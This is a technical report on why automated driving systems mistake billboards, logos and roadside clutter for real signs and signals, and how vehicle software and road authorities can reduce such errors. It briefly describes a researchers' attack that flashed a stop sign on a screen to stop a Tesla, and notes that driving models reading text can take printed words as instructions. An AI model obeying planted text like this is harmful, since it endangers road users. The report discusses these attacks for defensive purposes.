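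Business Insider describes another clip in which a truck carrying traffic lights confused a Tesla. Depth and size would not have helped the car rule the lights out, because they were real signal heads of the right size and shape. However, they were moving along the road with the truck and controlled no junction. Business Insider does not report that the car braked.

In China, a driver assistance system mistook the flashing red lamps on an official "slow" sign for a red light and braked hard, according to the article *我曾信任系统,直到它操控着车撞向石墩* (2025) in the Shanghai outlet Shangguan News (上观新闻). Kang Lin, who tests such systems professionally, told the outlet that he was driving at 90 km/h on an elevated road when he approached the sign, which had lost most of its lettering, leaving a ring of lamps. He had expected the error and already had his foot on the accelerator, so he overrode the braking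 almost at once.

This account comes from one witness, and the article doesn't give the make of car or the date of the drive. It is plausible, though, and the witness is an experienced tester. Two missing checks could have helped: comparing the lights with a map, if the map showed no signal on that stretch, and checking their position, because the lamps formed a ring around a panel. The problem is also partly one of maintenance, since repairing the sign would have removed it.

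### Pictures of vans and people

The most serious confirmed case occurred in 2024, when a Li Auto L9, a large Chinese SUV, braked abruptly on a highway in Hubei province and the car behind ran into it. Wu (2024), in *Smart Driving Error Led to Rear-End Shunt, China’s Li Auto Says*, reports that the manufacturer found the system had mistaken a truck pictured on a roadside billboard for a real one parked ahead. Police held the owner of the L9 fully responsible. Because the company admitted the error, this case is better established than any of the Tesla clips.

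The accounts differ in some details. The Autopian's *SUV With Emergency Braking Mistakes Billboard Ad For Real Car* describes vans instead of a truck and says the car passed under the billboard at just under 50 mph (80 km/h). If the billboard was above the road, its position as well as its depth would have revealed the error. The article also says the crash happened despite lidar, but notes that only the most expensive L9 has it. Wu identifies the car as an L9 Pro, apparently a cheaper version, so it may not have had lidar. The car had radar, but an expert quoted by Wu says that the radar in such systems is less sensitive to stationary objects, so a weak or absent radar return would have been poor grounds for ruling out a parked truck.

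Wu mentions an earlier case, from May 2023, in which a Li Auto L7 made an emergency stop for a runner pictured on a billboard. The two cases show that a production car can mistake a printed picture for a real object and cause a crash by braking for it. They don't show how often sign-reading systems make such errors, because detecting vehicles and people is a separate task with its own training data and braking rules.

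Measuring depth could prevent the Li Auto error, because a real van is several metres long and a completely flat one is suspicious. This might not work for signs, because a real stop sign is a flat sheet of metal, much like its picture on a billboard. Depth can distinguish the picture from a real sign only through its distance, its size or the panel around it.

A story from early 2026 is much weaker evidence. John McDermid, a software expert at the University of York who advises the British government on autonomous vehicles, described a driverless car that made an emergency stop for film actors pictured on the side of a bus. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* names Waymo in its headline, but the article says McDermid named no company and gave no date. Antena 3's *O mașină fără șofer a frânat brusc*, a Romanian report, places the event in London. The advertisement was for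 a film released in 2015, so the car may have been an early prototype. The actors were life-size, so the car could not have used their size to tell that they were a picture. It would have needed to recognise that they were flat and part of a bus.

### Robotaxis

There seems to be no confirmed public case of a robotaxi obeying a sign on a billboard or a logo. Robotaxis' documented problems with signs and signals don't involve lookalikes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, and that some stayed there, adding to the gridlock. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, so the delay was in deciding what to do next. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a car that tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock on a California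 freeway.

Detailed maps and lidar may well protect robotaxis from errors like Weedman's, since a stop sign halfway along a block would conflict with the map. But the lack of reports is only weak evidence for this, because passengers may not notice a brief false detection, and slight braking in city traffic looks like ordinary caution. The operators could settle the question using their logs.

### A stop sign visible for half a second

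Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel deliberately made a Tesla Model X on Autopilot stop by showing a stop sign for half a second within an advertisement on a screen. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues describe the test in *Demo*, presented in February 2021.

The result suggests that the car did not require a sign to stay in view for long. A camera that takes 30 frames a second captures 15 in half a second, far more than the two consecutive detections required by Wu, Amenta and colleagues' traffic light tracker. A real stop sign doesn't appear suddenly at close range and then vanish, so checking the sign's history could have exposed the error.

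Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) report in *Phantom of the ADAS* that a Tesla acted on its camera image even though its depth sensors did not support it. They suggest that Tesla probably preferred to be "better safe than sorry", and that developers had not trained the detectors to tell real objects from pictures of them. Both explanations are outsiders' guesses about Tesla's software. The test used a television on a campus road rather than a roadside billboard, and cars from that time are now more than five years old.

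If a brief image on a digital billboard can cause a false detection, the error may be hard to trace. Weedman found the cause of his car's braking because the poster was still there on his next drive, but a digital billboard may show a different advertisement by then.

Ismail (2026) reports in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* that driving models that read text can mistake printed words for instructions. But an industry source told him that no production car yet relied on such a model alone.

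### Why incidents give no rate

These cases show that such errors can happen, but not how often. Owners post strange or funny clips, and nobody films the thousands of billboards a car passes without reacting. Publicity can also encourage reports. After the 2020 video, Burger King offered a free Whopper to any Tesla owner whose car stopped at one of its signs.

The selection also favours false detections over misses. Everyone in the car notices a false stop, but if a billboard makes the camera miss a speed limit sign, the dashboard keeps showing the old limit and the driver may never find out. Misses could therefore be far more common than false detections and still hardly appear among the incidents.

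Official complaint figures have similar limits, since one complaint may cover many events and most events may lead to no complaint. In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating unexpected braking in about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after some 300 complaints, or about one for every 2,300 cars. According to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026), the number of reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA attributed the decline to software updates from early 2022. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed the investigation in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers.

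The updates probably helped, but complaint counts alone can't show how much, because owners' willingness to complain also changes. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) notes that complaints rose after Tesla stopped using radar in 2021 and also rose after the announcement of a braking recall that year. The first increase could be due to a change in how the cars behaved, and the second to publicity.

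These complaints also provide little evidence about billboards. Drivers described their cars slowing by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) at highway speed with no vehicle ahead, and none reported a complete stop like the one in Weedman's video. The published figures do not separate events by trigger.

### Data that would give a rate

To calculate a rate per billboard passed, someone has to count every pass, including those on which nothing happened. Manufacturers could do this from the logs of cars already on the road. For each pass, the log would need to record:

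- the place, time and software version
- whether driver assistance was on
- every sign, signal or obstacle the system reported, even if the car did not react
- any braking the system planned, in case the driver overrode it as Kang did

An analyst would then match the passes to a register of what each billboard displayed and when, and check the camera images to confirm the false detections. The study would also need similar stretches of road without billboards, because cars sometimes brake for no visible reason and only the extra braking near billboards counts as their effect.

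The average rate of false stops can be low even when one billboard causes them often. Suppose cars pass each of 1,000 billboards 100 times. One billboard shows a picture of a stop sign and causes 90 false stops, while the others cause none. The average is 90 stops in 100,000 passes, or 0.09%, but a driver whose commute passes that one billboard faces a false stop on nine trips out of ten.

A study of 100 of these billboards, chosen at random, has a 90% chance of missing the one that causes false stops, and would then record none in 10,000 passes. An analyst who treated those passes as independent and divided 3 by their number would conclude that the rate is below 0.03%, a third of its true value. Counting each billboard as one observation would show only that fewer than about 3% of billboards cause false stops. A useful study therefore needs many different billboards more than many passes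 of each, and it should report a separate rate for billboards that show lookalikes.

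## Reducing clutter errors in the vehicle

Developers can reduce clutter errors at every stage, from training the detector to deciding which signs apply to the car. Most remedies reject doubtful candidate signs, but a rule that rejects lookalikes usually rejects some real signs too. Lazar and colleagues measured what several stages contribute to the Qualcomm system.

| Change | Measure | Before | After |
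|---|---|---|---|
| Final tracker instead of single frames | Precision | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Final tracker instead of single frames | Recall | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Laser data added to the camera | Average precision | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Laser data added when identifying backs of signs | Precision for "back of sign" | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Lane polygon added to the 5-metre rule | Precision for "relevant" | 0.54 | 0.64 |
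| Lane polygon added to the 5-metre rule | Recall for "relevant" | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Most of the gains are small, and a developer can't add them up because the tests measured different things. None of the tests isolated the effect of clutter, so a change that helps a little on average might help much more, or not at all, beside a billboard.

### Training on lookalikes

Hard negatives are training examples that resemble signs but are labeled "not a sign". Ordinary training makes little use of them. Many detectors first propose regions of the image that might contain an object, then train on a random sample of those regions, usually 256 per image. Most background regions show sky, road or plain wall, which the network already rejects. If an image has 2,000 background regions and training uses 200 of them, a region showing a red logo has only a one in ten chance of being selected.

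*Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (2019) selects training regions by ranking them instead of drawing them at random. The program calculates the loss, or penalty for a wrong answer, for each leading candidate region and trains only on those with a high loss. It ranks signs and background separately so that each training step includes both. A logo that the network misclassifies as a sign has a high loss, so it stays in the training sample until the network learns to reject it.

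Ranking can't help with lookalikes that are missing from the training images. *Simultaneous Traffic Sign Detection and Boundary Estimation using Convolutional Neural Network* (2018) points out that earlier detectors were trained only on images with at least one traffic sign, and that such images seldom also contain advertising signs or other confusing objects. The researchers therefore added images that contained confusing objects but no traffic signs, and found that this helped. TS-DETR, a 2025 detector cited in a survey by Zhao and colleagues, augments the negative samples as well as the positive ones. Augmentation usually means adding altered copies, so one photograph of a logo can provide examples at many sizes and angles.

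The Indian night-time dataset from *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* has 14,044 labelled boards, including 4,204 advertisements and 1,773 "unknown" boards that were too small, blurred or hidden to identify. The dataset also has 4,000 night images without signs. The team did not compare detectors trained with and without these extra classes, so their benefit is unmeasured. The team found that a detector trained only on daytime images had an average precision of 5% at night, compared with 92% after training on night images. Training on daytime photos of lookalikes may prepare a detector just as badly for a lit shop sign.

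Hard negatives can also teach a detector to miss signs. Annotators overlook some real signs, and ranking negatives by loss will favour these because the network detects a sign where none is labelled. In the Indian dataset, checkers had to add about 3% of the boxes after the first round of labelling.

Posters of real signs are a harder problem, because training on them can cause the error Jalopnik warned about, where the vehicle misses a real stop sign in front of a billboard. A developer who adds such posters to the training data should also add real signs in front of billboards, and test on both.

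### Rejecting unknown signs

A classifier whose only categories are traffic signs will label every bounding box as one of those signs, even if the box contains a pub logo. Developers can add a rule that rejects anything too unlike the known signs.

Zhu, Sidhu and colleagues (2025), in *SignRAG*, describe a system with a rule of this kind. It works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model describes the sign in words.
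2. A second model turns the description into a list of 3,072 numbers.
3. The system compares this list with stored lists for the 303 regulatory sign designs used in Ohio and retrieves the five closest.
4. A language model chooses among the five.

The rejection rule uses the distance between the new list and the stored ones. Advertisements, warning signs and other signs outside the 303 designs tend to lie further away, so a distance threshold can remove them before the last step. The team plots the distances for signs inside and outside the set as two curves and calls the separation clear. But it gives no error rates for any threshold, so a buyer can't tell how many real signs the rule would reject.

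SignRAG correctly identified 95.6% of clean reference images and 82.5% of 181 signs photographed on Ohio roads. The team attributes the lower accuracy on road photographs to conditions such as complex backgrounds, lighting and viewing angle, but did not test these separately.

The system is also too slow for driving. It took 3.99 seconds on average, long enough for a car at 108 km/h to travel 120 metres, and 32 seconds at worst. Zhu's team recommends it for processing recordings, where the delay doesn't matter. A developer could run it on fleet footage to find lookalikes and use them as hard negatives.

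A distance threshold probably wouldn't reject a printed picture of a stop sign, because its description would closely match the stored one for a real stop sign. It is more likely to reject a new temporary sign with unusual wording. A safer system keeps "unknown sign" separate from "advertisement", so that the car can slow down or ask for help when it can't identify an official-looking board. SignRAG makes it easier to cover new sign designs, since each one can be added to the database without retraining.

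### Confirmation over several frames

Trackers remove brief false detections by accepting an object only after it appears in several frames. Suppose a distractor has a 1% chance of causing a false detection in any one frame and stays in view for 20 frames. If the frames are independent, the chance of at least one false detection is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If the tracker requires detections in three consecutive frames, a false run could start at any of 18 frames, each with a probability of 0.01³, so the chance of accepting the distractor falls to about 0.002%.

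The same rule also makes the vehicle less likely to accept real signs. The 73% in this table is the share of signs that the Qualcomm detector found in single images of difficult scenes, and the 95% for a printed stop sign is invented.

| Object | Chance of detection per frame | Frames in view | Accepted after one detection | Accepted after three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random distractor | 1% | 20 | 18% | 0.002% |
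| Real sign, clear view | 73% | 20 | Over 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Real sign seen between two lorries | 73% | 5 | 99.9% | 60% |
| Printed stop sign | 95% | 20 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Requiring a sign to be detected in three consecutive frames does little harm when the view is clear. But the vehicle would then miss 40% of signs that are visible for only five frames, which traffic has already made hard to see.

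The calculation fails for the printed stop sign because the detector's errors aren't independent from frame to frame. Whatever caused the detector to accept the sign in one frame is still there in the next, and the picture gets larger and sharper as the car approaches. An average error rate of 1% per frame could mean that the detector accepts each distractor in one frame out of a hundred, or that it accepts one distractor in a hundred in every frame. In the second case, no number of confirming frames would help.

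Wu and colleagues' traffic light tracker relies on false detections seldom recurring in the same place, but the Qualcomm results suggest that many do. For every 100 real signs, a recall of 0.73 and a precision of 0.66 imply about 38 false detections, while the final tracker's 0.74 and 0.71 imply about 30. If the false detections had been independent from frame to frame, a tracker should have removed far more than a fifth of them. Some may be badly placed boxes around real signs, which this test counts as false, so the figures don't prove that lookalikes caused the false detections.

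A longer confirmation period would stop some attacks and glitches. Requiring one second of continuous detection would have rejected the stop sign that researchers flashed on a screen for half a second, but a car at 108 km/h travels 30 metres in that time. In Lazar's tests, filling gaps between detections by interpolation raised recall from 0.71 to 0.72 but lowered precision from 0.71 to 0.70, because interpolation can also extend a short-lived false detection.

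Traffic lights change in a fixed order, which provides another way to check detections. Wu's team used a hidden Markov model that combines the detector's confidence in each colour with the probability of each change of state, so a single frame of "green" in the middle of a red phase has little effect. Together with tracking, this raised classification accuracy from 92.8% to 96.0% on closed test sites. Taking the most frequent colour over recent frames is slower to register a change. With a 30-frame window, the system would keep reporting red for about 15 frames after the light turned green, or half a second at 30 frames a second.

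The Toronto system still missed 659 lights in the test. Lost data messages caused some of these misses, and others resulted from waiting for a second detection, a tradeoff Wu and colleagues accept.

### Distance, size and reflectivity

A laser scanner can measure how far away a possible sign is, and therefore how large it is. In the Qualcomm detector, laser data helped most with small signs, raising average precision from 0.46 to 0.51, compared with a rise from 0.89 to 0.90 for large signs. The network uses the data to check that a possible sign is at a plausible distance and height for a roadside sign. It gives most weight to places that are both flat and highly reflective, which is meant to reduce the influence of metal barriers.

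The laser and camera must be closely aligned. At 100 metres, an error of half a degree shifts the laser points by 0.87 metres, more than the width of a 0.75-metre sign. Lazar and colleagues abandoned an earlier detector that located signs directly in three dimensions, partly because angular errors of less than a degree or timing errors of a few milliseconds shifted the laser data off the signs in the image. The current version uses the laser to supplement the camera and learns to correct small shifts.

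A car without a laser can estimate distance from its own movement. If an object's width in the image grows from *w*₁ to *w*₂ pixels while the car drives *s* metres towards it, its distance at the start was

*d* = *s* × *w*₂ / (*w*₂ − *w*₁)

The school bus billboard that stopped a Tesla in 2021 had a printed stop sign about 2.5 metres wide. In the example camera, the sign would grow from 67 to 83 pixels wide as the car drove from 100 to 80 metres away. The formula estimates the starting distance as 20 × 83/16, or about 104 metres, and an object 67 pixels wide at that distance must be about 2.6 metres across. That is over three times as wide as the 0.75-metre stop sign in the earlier example, so a size limit would reject it. A limit set too tightly would also reject real signs made larger than usual for fast roads, and no size limit can reject a picture printed at life size.

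Reflectivity might help a vehicle distinguish a real sign from a life-size picture of one. A real sign face returns laser light strongly, while an ordinary poster or video screen presumably doesn't. The Qualcomm system already uses reflectivity to identify the backs of signs. If the camera classifies a sign as facing the car but the laser return is weak, the system reclassifies it as the back of a sign and discards it as irrelevant. The same rule could also discard a stop sign printed on a poster, although the team reports no test of this.

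The rule could also discard real signs. A dirty or badly worn sign may reflect little light, and an electronic speed limit sign shows its digits with lamps instead of a reflective face. A developer should therefore measure reflectivity on old and electronic signs before using it to reject candidates, and make exceptions where necessary.

### Signs inside larger panels

Lazar and colleagues test whether a sign is embedded in a larger panel by checking that its box lies inside the panel's box, that the centres of the two objects are close enough to suggest contact, and that both face the same way. The distance condition excludes signs that only appear to overlap the panel, such as a speed limit sign several metres in front of an information board. Once a sign passes the test in any frame, the system marks it as embedded for as long as it tracks the sign. The test reached 99% recall and 99%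 precision on traffic signs.

It would not, by itself, catch a stop sign printed on a billboard, because the detector may not register the billboard as a panel. Even if it does, the printed sign may be too far from the billboard's centre. On a billboard 12 metres wide, a stop sign near one end could be 4 metres from the centre, and the paper doesn't give the maximum distance allowed between the two centres.

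If the picture passes, it gets the same mark as a real sign on an information board, so the system would need another classifier to determine whether the larger panel is official. That classifier could also make errors. Because the mark is permanent, one bad distance measurement could make the system treat a real stop sign as part of the billboard behind it for the whole approach.

A language model could judge the scene as a whole instead. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) tested a monitor that works this way in a driving simulator, on scenes that included stop signs on billboards and trucks carrying traffic lights. An object detector described each scene, and the language model judged whether anything in it could mislead the car. The monitor did much better than two statistical methods. Most of its errors came from the object detector, which in one scene described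 a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. A car that trusted this description could have driven past the sign.

*Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports the opposite error. GPT-4o judged a stop sign on a billboard to be normal, calling it an important safety reminder. In another scene, it flagged a truck carrying a traffic light, but only because the truck was out of line. Current models may well do better, but they would also have to answer quickly enough at driving speed.

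### Maps

The software can use a map to narrow its search for traffic lights. It takes a light's position from the map, calculates where the light should appear in the image, and runs the detector only in a box around that point. For a light 100 metres away, an error of 1 metre in the car's position moves the light by 27 pixels in the example camera's image, and an error of half a degree in the car's heading moves it by another 23. A box with a 50-pixel margin around the signal head would allow for both errors and still cover less than 1% of a 1,920 by 1,080 image. The box would exclude most brake lights and shop signs, but not a red neon sign directly behind the signal.

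A detector that searches only the boxes where the map predicts a light can miss an unmapped signal, such as a temporary one set up by a road crew. Wu and colleagues note that search boxes fail with new lights and with large errors in the map or the car's position. Their system instead searches the whole image first, then matches the lights it finds to those on the map. This matching cut the average error in a light's estimated position from 1.19 to 0.39 metres. The system creates no track for a mapped light that isn't in the image. It does track lights that appear in the image but aren't on the map, estimating their distance from the standard size of a signal.

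This design keeps lookalikes as well as temporary signals. Wu's system has separate settings for mapped and unmapped lights, so a developer could filter out more of the brief reflections by requiring ten frames instead of two for unmapped lights. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, the vehicle would travel less than 4 metres farther before accepting an unmapped light.

The car can check signs against a map in the same way, but road works can put a real stop sign where the map shows no junction. If the car ignored every unmapped sign, it would miss signs too new to be on the map. A better rule depends on the consequences of a mistake. The car might wait for more evidence before accepting a higher speed limit, but begin to slow gently for an unmapped stop sign while it checks the sign's size and distance.

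Manufacturers can use their own cars to keep maps current. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet, 2026) describes a design in which a car reports a change and a central server requests detections from other cars passing through the area. The server groups detections that lie close together and updates the map when its quality is high enough. The researchers simulated fleets of 5 to 50 cars. Each simulated car recognised 95% of signs correctly, missed 10%, and had a false detection rate of about 2%, based on what the researchers consider typical for a front camera.

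The paper names billboards and poles as sources of false detections, but its simulation places these detections at random within the camera's view. Grouping removes random errors easily, since two cars seldom make the same one in the same place. A real billboard stays in one place, so if it causes a false detection in one car, it will probably do the same in others with the same camera and software. Their detections will form a group, as those of a real sign would. The server could then add a stop sign that doesn't exist, and the map would confirm the error for every later car. To prevent this, the operator could have a person check the images before the server adds a stop sign, or require agreement between cars with different vision systems.

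### Relevance of signs

For every 100 signs that apply to the car, Lazar's 5-metre rule also lets through about 76 that don't. Adding the polygon drawn from the lanes cuts the 76 to about 50.

The polygon is therefore a clear improvement, but both versions discard 11% of the signs that apply. The full Qualcomm system failed to detect only 0.49% of signs in general driving. These figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different tests and the full system has further relevance checks. But given the size of the gap, a developer may gain more by improving the relevance filter than by improving a detector that already works well.

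The filter also depends on the map's lane geometry. If a contractor shifts the lanes for road works and the map still shows the old layout, a temporary sign beside the new lane may be outside the polygon, and the car would ignore it even though the camera had read it correctly.

The Qualcomm system treats signs as relevant only within 100 metres, which keeps many distant signs out of the driving decision but halves the warning distance. A shorter cut-off would remove more clutter but leave less time to brake.

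### Relevance of traffic lights

A map can link each signal to the lanes it governs, so the car can identify which signals apply to it as long as the map is current and the car knows which lane it is in. Polley and colleagues developed their arrow-matching method for places without such a map. The method starts from the road arrows because they are larger and easier to see than the signals. When all the signals show the same state, the car can skip the matching because choosing the wrong signal would make no difference.

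A correct list of relevant signals may not be enough to determine what a car can do. For example, a lane may allow drivers to go straight on or turn left, with a green light for going straight and a red arrow for the turn. Both signals are relevant, so if a system reports only relevance, the planning software still has to work out which movement each one controls. According to *One Perception, All Maneuvers* (2026), most methods output only a list of detected lights or one overall estimate of relevance. The paper argues for reporting the colour and permission for each possible manoeuvre instead.

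Assigning each signal to a manoeuvre would make some errors easier to contain. For example, a shop light mistaken for a red turn arrow need not affect a car going straight on. But the system could also assign a real red light to the wrong manoeuvre and let the car drive through it. For each manoeuvre, a test should therefore count "go" errors at red lights separately from "stop" errors at green lights.

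### Filters in series

Small losses add up when a sign has to pass several filters. The Qualcomm readability classifier, which comes before the relevance filter, accepts 93% of readable signs. If the relevance filter then keeps 89% of those that apply, and the two filters make independent errors, about 83% of readable signs that apply pass both. The real figure could be higher, since a car has many chances to detect each sign, or lower beside a billboard or behind a parked van, where the same obstruction may cause both filters to fail.

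Developers can limit these losses by having each stage lower a doubtful sign's score instead of discarding the sign. The car would then keep a stop sign with a weak laser return if the map showed a junction there, but would reject one with a weak return, an implausible size and no junction on the map. The car should also log every rejected candidate and the reason for rejection, so that testers can switch off one filter at a time, replay the recording and count how many real signs the car recovers.

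## Arranging signs and signals so that machines can pick them out

When a road authority takes down a redundant sign, it changes the scene for every passing vehicle, not only those with updated software. The authority can work in six steps: list what is in view, remove what nobody needs, separate what remains, raise its contrast, make clear which lane each sign and signal applies to, and check the result by driving past with a camera. Most of this should help human drivers too, but there is little direct evidence of how much it helps cameras.

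### What the US manual recommends

American road authorities take their rules from the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), published by the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) was the first to include a part on automated vehicles, Part 5. The manual has four types of provision. According to training slides from WisDOT, Wisconsin's transportation department, a "standard" is mandatory, "guidance" is recommended, an "option" is neither required nor recommended, and "support" is only information.

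Part 5 is weak by that scale. Its opening paragraph, which Texas's version repeats, states that agencies don't have to use its provisions. Most of its recommendations apply only to agencies "seeking to better accommodate" driving automation, and are only to "consider" each measure. Four general principles are slightly firmer, because agencies "should apply" them when they review their devices with automated vehicles in mind. The only standard in Part 5 requires that any machine-readable graphics on signs be invisible to the human eye.

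These are the provisions that bear on clutter, with one on LEDs. The last column is an inference from how vision systems fail.

| Part 5 recommendation | Wording | Error it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Remove extraneous devices | "Should apply" | Obeying a sign that doesn't apply |
| Spread signs and information along the road | "Should consider" | Misses and wrong classes from crowding |
| Associate each sign clearly with its lane or road | "Should consider" | Obeying a sign for another lane |
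| Place signals consistently along a corridor, overhead or at the roadside | "Should consider" | Misses |
| Use consistent numbers of signal faces and uniform displays | "Should consider" | Obeying a signal for another lane |
| Fit signals with backplates that have retroreflective borders | "Should consider" | Misses |
| Attend to the refresh rate of LED signs and signals | "Should consider" | Misses and misreadings, with or without clutter |

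Part 5 gives no minimum spacing, contrast or refresh rate for any of these, so an authority can follow all of them without knowing whether it has done enough. A car maker also can't assume that a road meets any particular level.

The federal rule took effect on 18 January 2024, according to Caltrans' *California MUTCD 2026 (Draft)* (2024), and states had two years to adopt it. Texas did so in November 2025. California's edition, which includes Caltrans' *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), dates from 18 January 2026, and Minnesota's took effect the same month. Guidance does not become a requirement when a state adopts the rule. A January 2026 proposal from the National Committee on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, which advises on the manual, would mostly change Part 5's wording.

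### List what is in view

The survey should start with images taken at the height of a car's camera, by day and by night, because a plan of the junction shows where the signs stand but not what is behind them. For each sign and signal, the authority can record its position, the lanes it governs, the distance at which it first becomes visible, and its background. The authority should also record commercial displays and objects that look like signs or signals, even where it has no power over them.

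Each official sign also needs a reason to be there, such as a speed limit order or a hazard that still exists, and signs without one are candidates for removal.

Existing methods for describing backgrounds rely on human judgement. FHWA's *Sign Luminance Requirements for Various Background Complexities* describes a procedure in which raters score a site on four scales to separate simple backgrounds from complex ones at night. This effort is worthwhile for human drivers, because a study of yellow warning signs, cited in a National Academies guide, found that the visual complexity of the scene mattered more than any other factor for seeing a sign at night. For cameras, the authority can add the spacing and contrast measures described earlier, calculated from the same images.

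### Remove what nobody needs

FHWA already tells agencies to keep warning signs to a minimum, and to remove or cover them when a seasonal or temporary hazard is absent. The *MUTCD 11th Edition* explains that unnecessary warnings breed disrespect for all signs. A camera system may instead obey a sign that a local driver would ignore, so reading an old road works sign correctly can do more harm than missing it.

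General notices are also easy to reduce in number. FHWA's *Traffic Control Device Conspicuity* (2013), a set of four studies of human drivers, suggests that one large anti-littering sign at the entrance to a town is likely to work better than many small ones at intersections.

Britain has made removing signs a national policy. The Department for Transport issued advice on reducing sign clutter in 2013 and revised its sign regulations in 2016, partly so that councils could put up fewer signs. Other countries could use the same method, but the policy was meant to benefit people and streets, so it produced no measurements of camera errors.

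Withdrawn sign designs can be slow to disappear. MnLTAP's *Signs of the times*, a guide to Minnesota's new manual, lists several designs the state has withdrawn, including "Share the Road" plaques. Agencies have no compliance date for removing them and are to do so by attrition. Old and new designs will stand on the same roads for years, which works against the uniformity that Part 5 recommends. An authority could avoid this on an important corridor by replacing all the old signs at once.

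### Separate what remains

Sign spreading means placing signs at intervals along the road instead of grouping them. Some research on people supports it. FHWA's 2013 report cites a Finnish experiment in which people had more trouble identifying a sign out of the corner of the eye when other signs stood above and below it. The crowding experiments on neural networks also suggest that spreading signs would help, although none of them used road signs.

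The benefit to a camera depends on distance. Suppose two signs, each 0.75 metres wide, share a post with 5 centimetres between them. Even at 50 metres, the gap is under 3 pixels wide in the example camera from earlier sections, so the signs' features can merge for almost the whole approach. Now suppose the authority moves one sign 60 metres upstream, with both signs 3 metres to the side of the camera's path.

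| Distance to first sign | Distance to second sign | Gap between them in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Over 210 m | Over 270 m | None (the signs overlap) |
| 140 m | 200 m | 5 px |
| 70 m | 130 m | 31 px |
| Passed | 60 m | Second sign stands alone |

On a straight road, signs spaced out along the roadside still appear close together at long range. By the time the car is 130 metres from the second sign, or 4.7 seconds away at 100 km/h, the two signs are about two cells apart on a feature map with a stride of 16. For the last 60 metres, or 2.2 seconds, the second sign has no close neighbour, and a camera taking 30 frames a second captures about 65 frames in that time.

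The authority can't spread signs without limit. FHWA's 2013 report strongly discourages placing warnings further upstream than the manual suggests, because drivers soon forget them. At complex freeway interchanges, drivers may have to make several decisions within a limited time (FHWA, *Freeway Guide Sign Performance at Complex Interchanges*, 2024), so there may be no free stretch of road to move a sign to.

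### Raise the contrast

The 2013 FHWA report has the best measurements of how a background affects drivers' ability to detect a sign. Thirteen drivers sat in a simulator and kept their eyes on a cross while a road scene appeared for a tenth of a second. They then reported whether the scene contained a particular sign. The researchers moved the cross away from the sign's position until the drivers began to make mistakes. A larger angle between the cross and the sign at that point means the sign is easier to detect.

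The angle, averaged over three signs, was 54 degrees against trees, 51 on a suburban street, 39 in front of a car park and 29 on an urban street. A fluorescent yellow-green pedestrian warning sign averaged 50 degrees, an ordinary yellow one 45 and a black-on-white speed limit sign 36. Speed limit signs were about half as detectable against pale or cluttered backgrounds as against dark, plain ones. FHWA concluded that clutter did not affect the yellow-green sign.

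That conclusion needs some caution. The simulator couldn't measure angles above 60 degrees, and some drivers reached this limit with the warning signs in the plainer scenes. The true angles there may have been larger, so clutter may have reduced the angles for these signs more than the figures suggest. The researchers also note that the yellow-green sign contrasted with every background they used. It might lose its advantage next to a yellow-green shopfront.

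Clutter had much less effect on reading. Twelve drivers saw signs for 0.15 seconds, at up to 15 degrees from where they were looking. The background did not significantly affect how well they read speed limits, and it only slightly affected how well they read text warnings. The slight effect did not follow the amount of clutter, since drivers read warnings worst in the least cluttered scene.

The effect of colour contrast could carry over to cameras, because a detector's first filters also respond to differences between a sign and its surroundings. The angles do not apply to a fixed camera, which has no point of gaze. An equivalent camera test would measure how far away a detector first finds the same sign in front of trees and in front of a car park, but no such test seems to have been published. The reading result probably applies to systems that crop the image to the sign before classifying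 it, but it is a poor guide to models that interpret a whole scene at once.

Researchers have tested sign colours with cameras, though not in controlled clutter. In Virginia, Kassing and colleagues found that white letters on blue or brown signs were the most legible in daytime images. They suggest using dark signs with white letters for information that vehicles need, especially where the letters are small. Authorities can't recolour warning signs, because the colour is part of the meaning, but they can choose a sign's background. For example, it costs little to move a white speed limit sign from in front of a pale wall to in front of a dark hedge.

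FHWA also suggests larger signs, contrasting borders and yellow "notice" plaques for regulatory signs in poor surroundings. Its later road tests, reported in *Enhancing Conspicuity for Standard Signs and Retroreflectivity Strips on Posts*, had mixed results. In New Hampshire, average speeds did not change significantly with a larger speed limit sign, a duplicate in the median or a reflective strip on the post. A reflective strip at a railway crossing seemed to help, as the measured rate of vehicles stopping on the tracks in a queue fell from 54% to 37%. In Iowa, a flashing beacon on a stop sign slowed southbound traffic by 2.6 mph (4.2 km/h) at first and 1.9 mph (3.1 km/h) some months later, but northbound traffic slowed at first and then sped up.

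These tests measured what drivers did, and a driver may notice a speed limit and ignore it, so the results are weak evidence about whether a detector would find the sign more easily. Flags, beacons and extra panels also change the sign's outline, so an authority should test them with several cars before using them to help machines.

### Backplates for signals

A backplate is a dark panel that surrounds a signal head and gives the lamps a uniform background. FHWA's *Backplates with Retroreflective Borders* describes adding a yellow reflective border 1 to 3 inches (2.5 to 7.6 centimetres) wide, which also makes the signal easier to see during a power cut.

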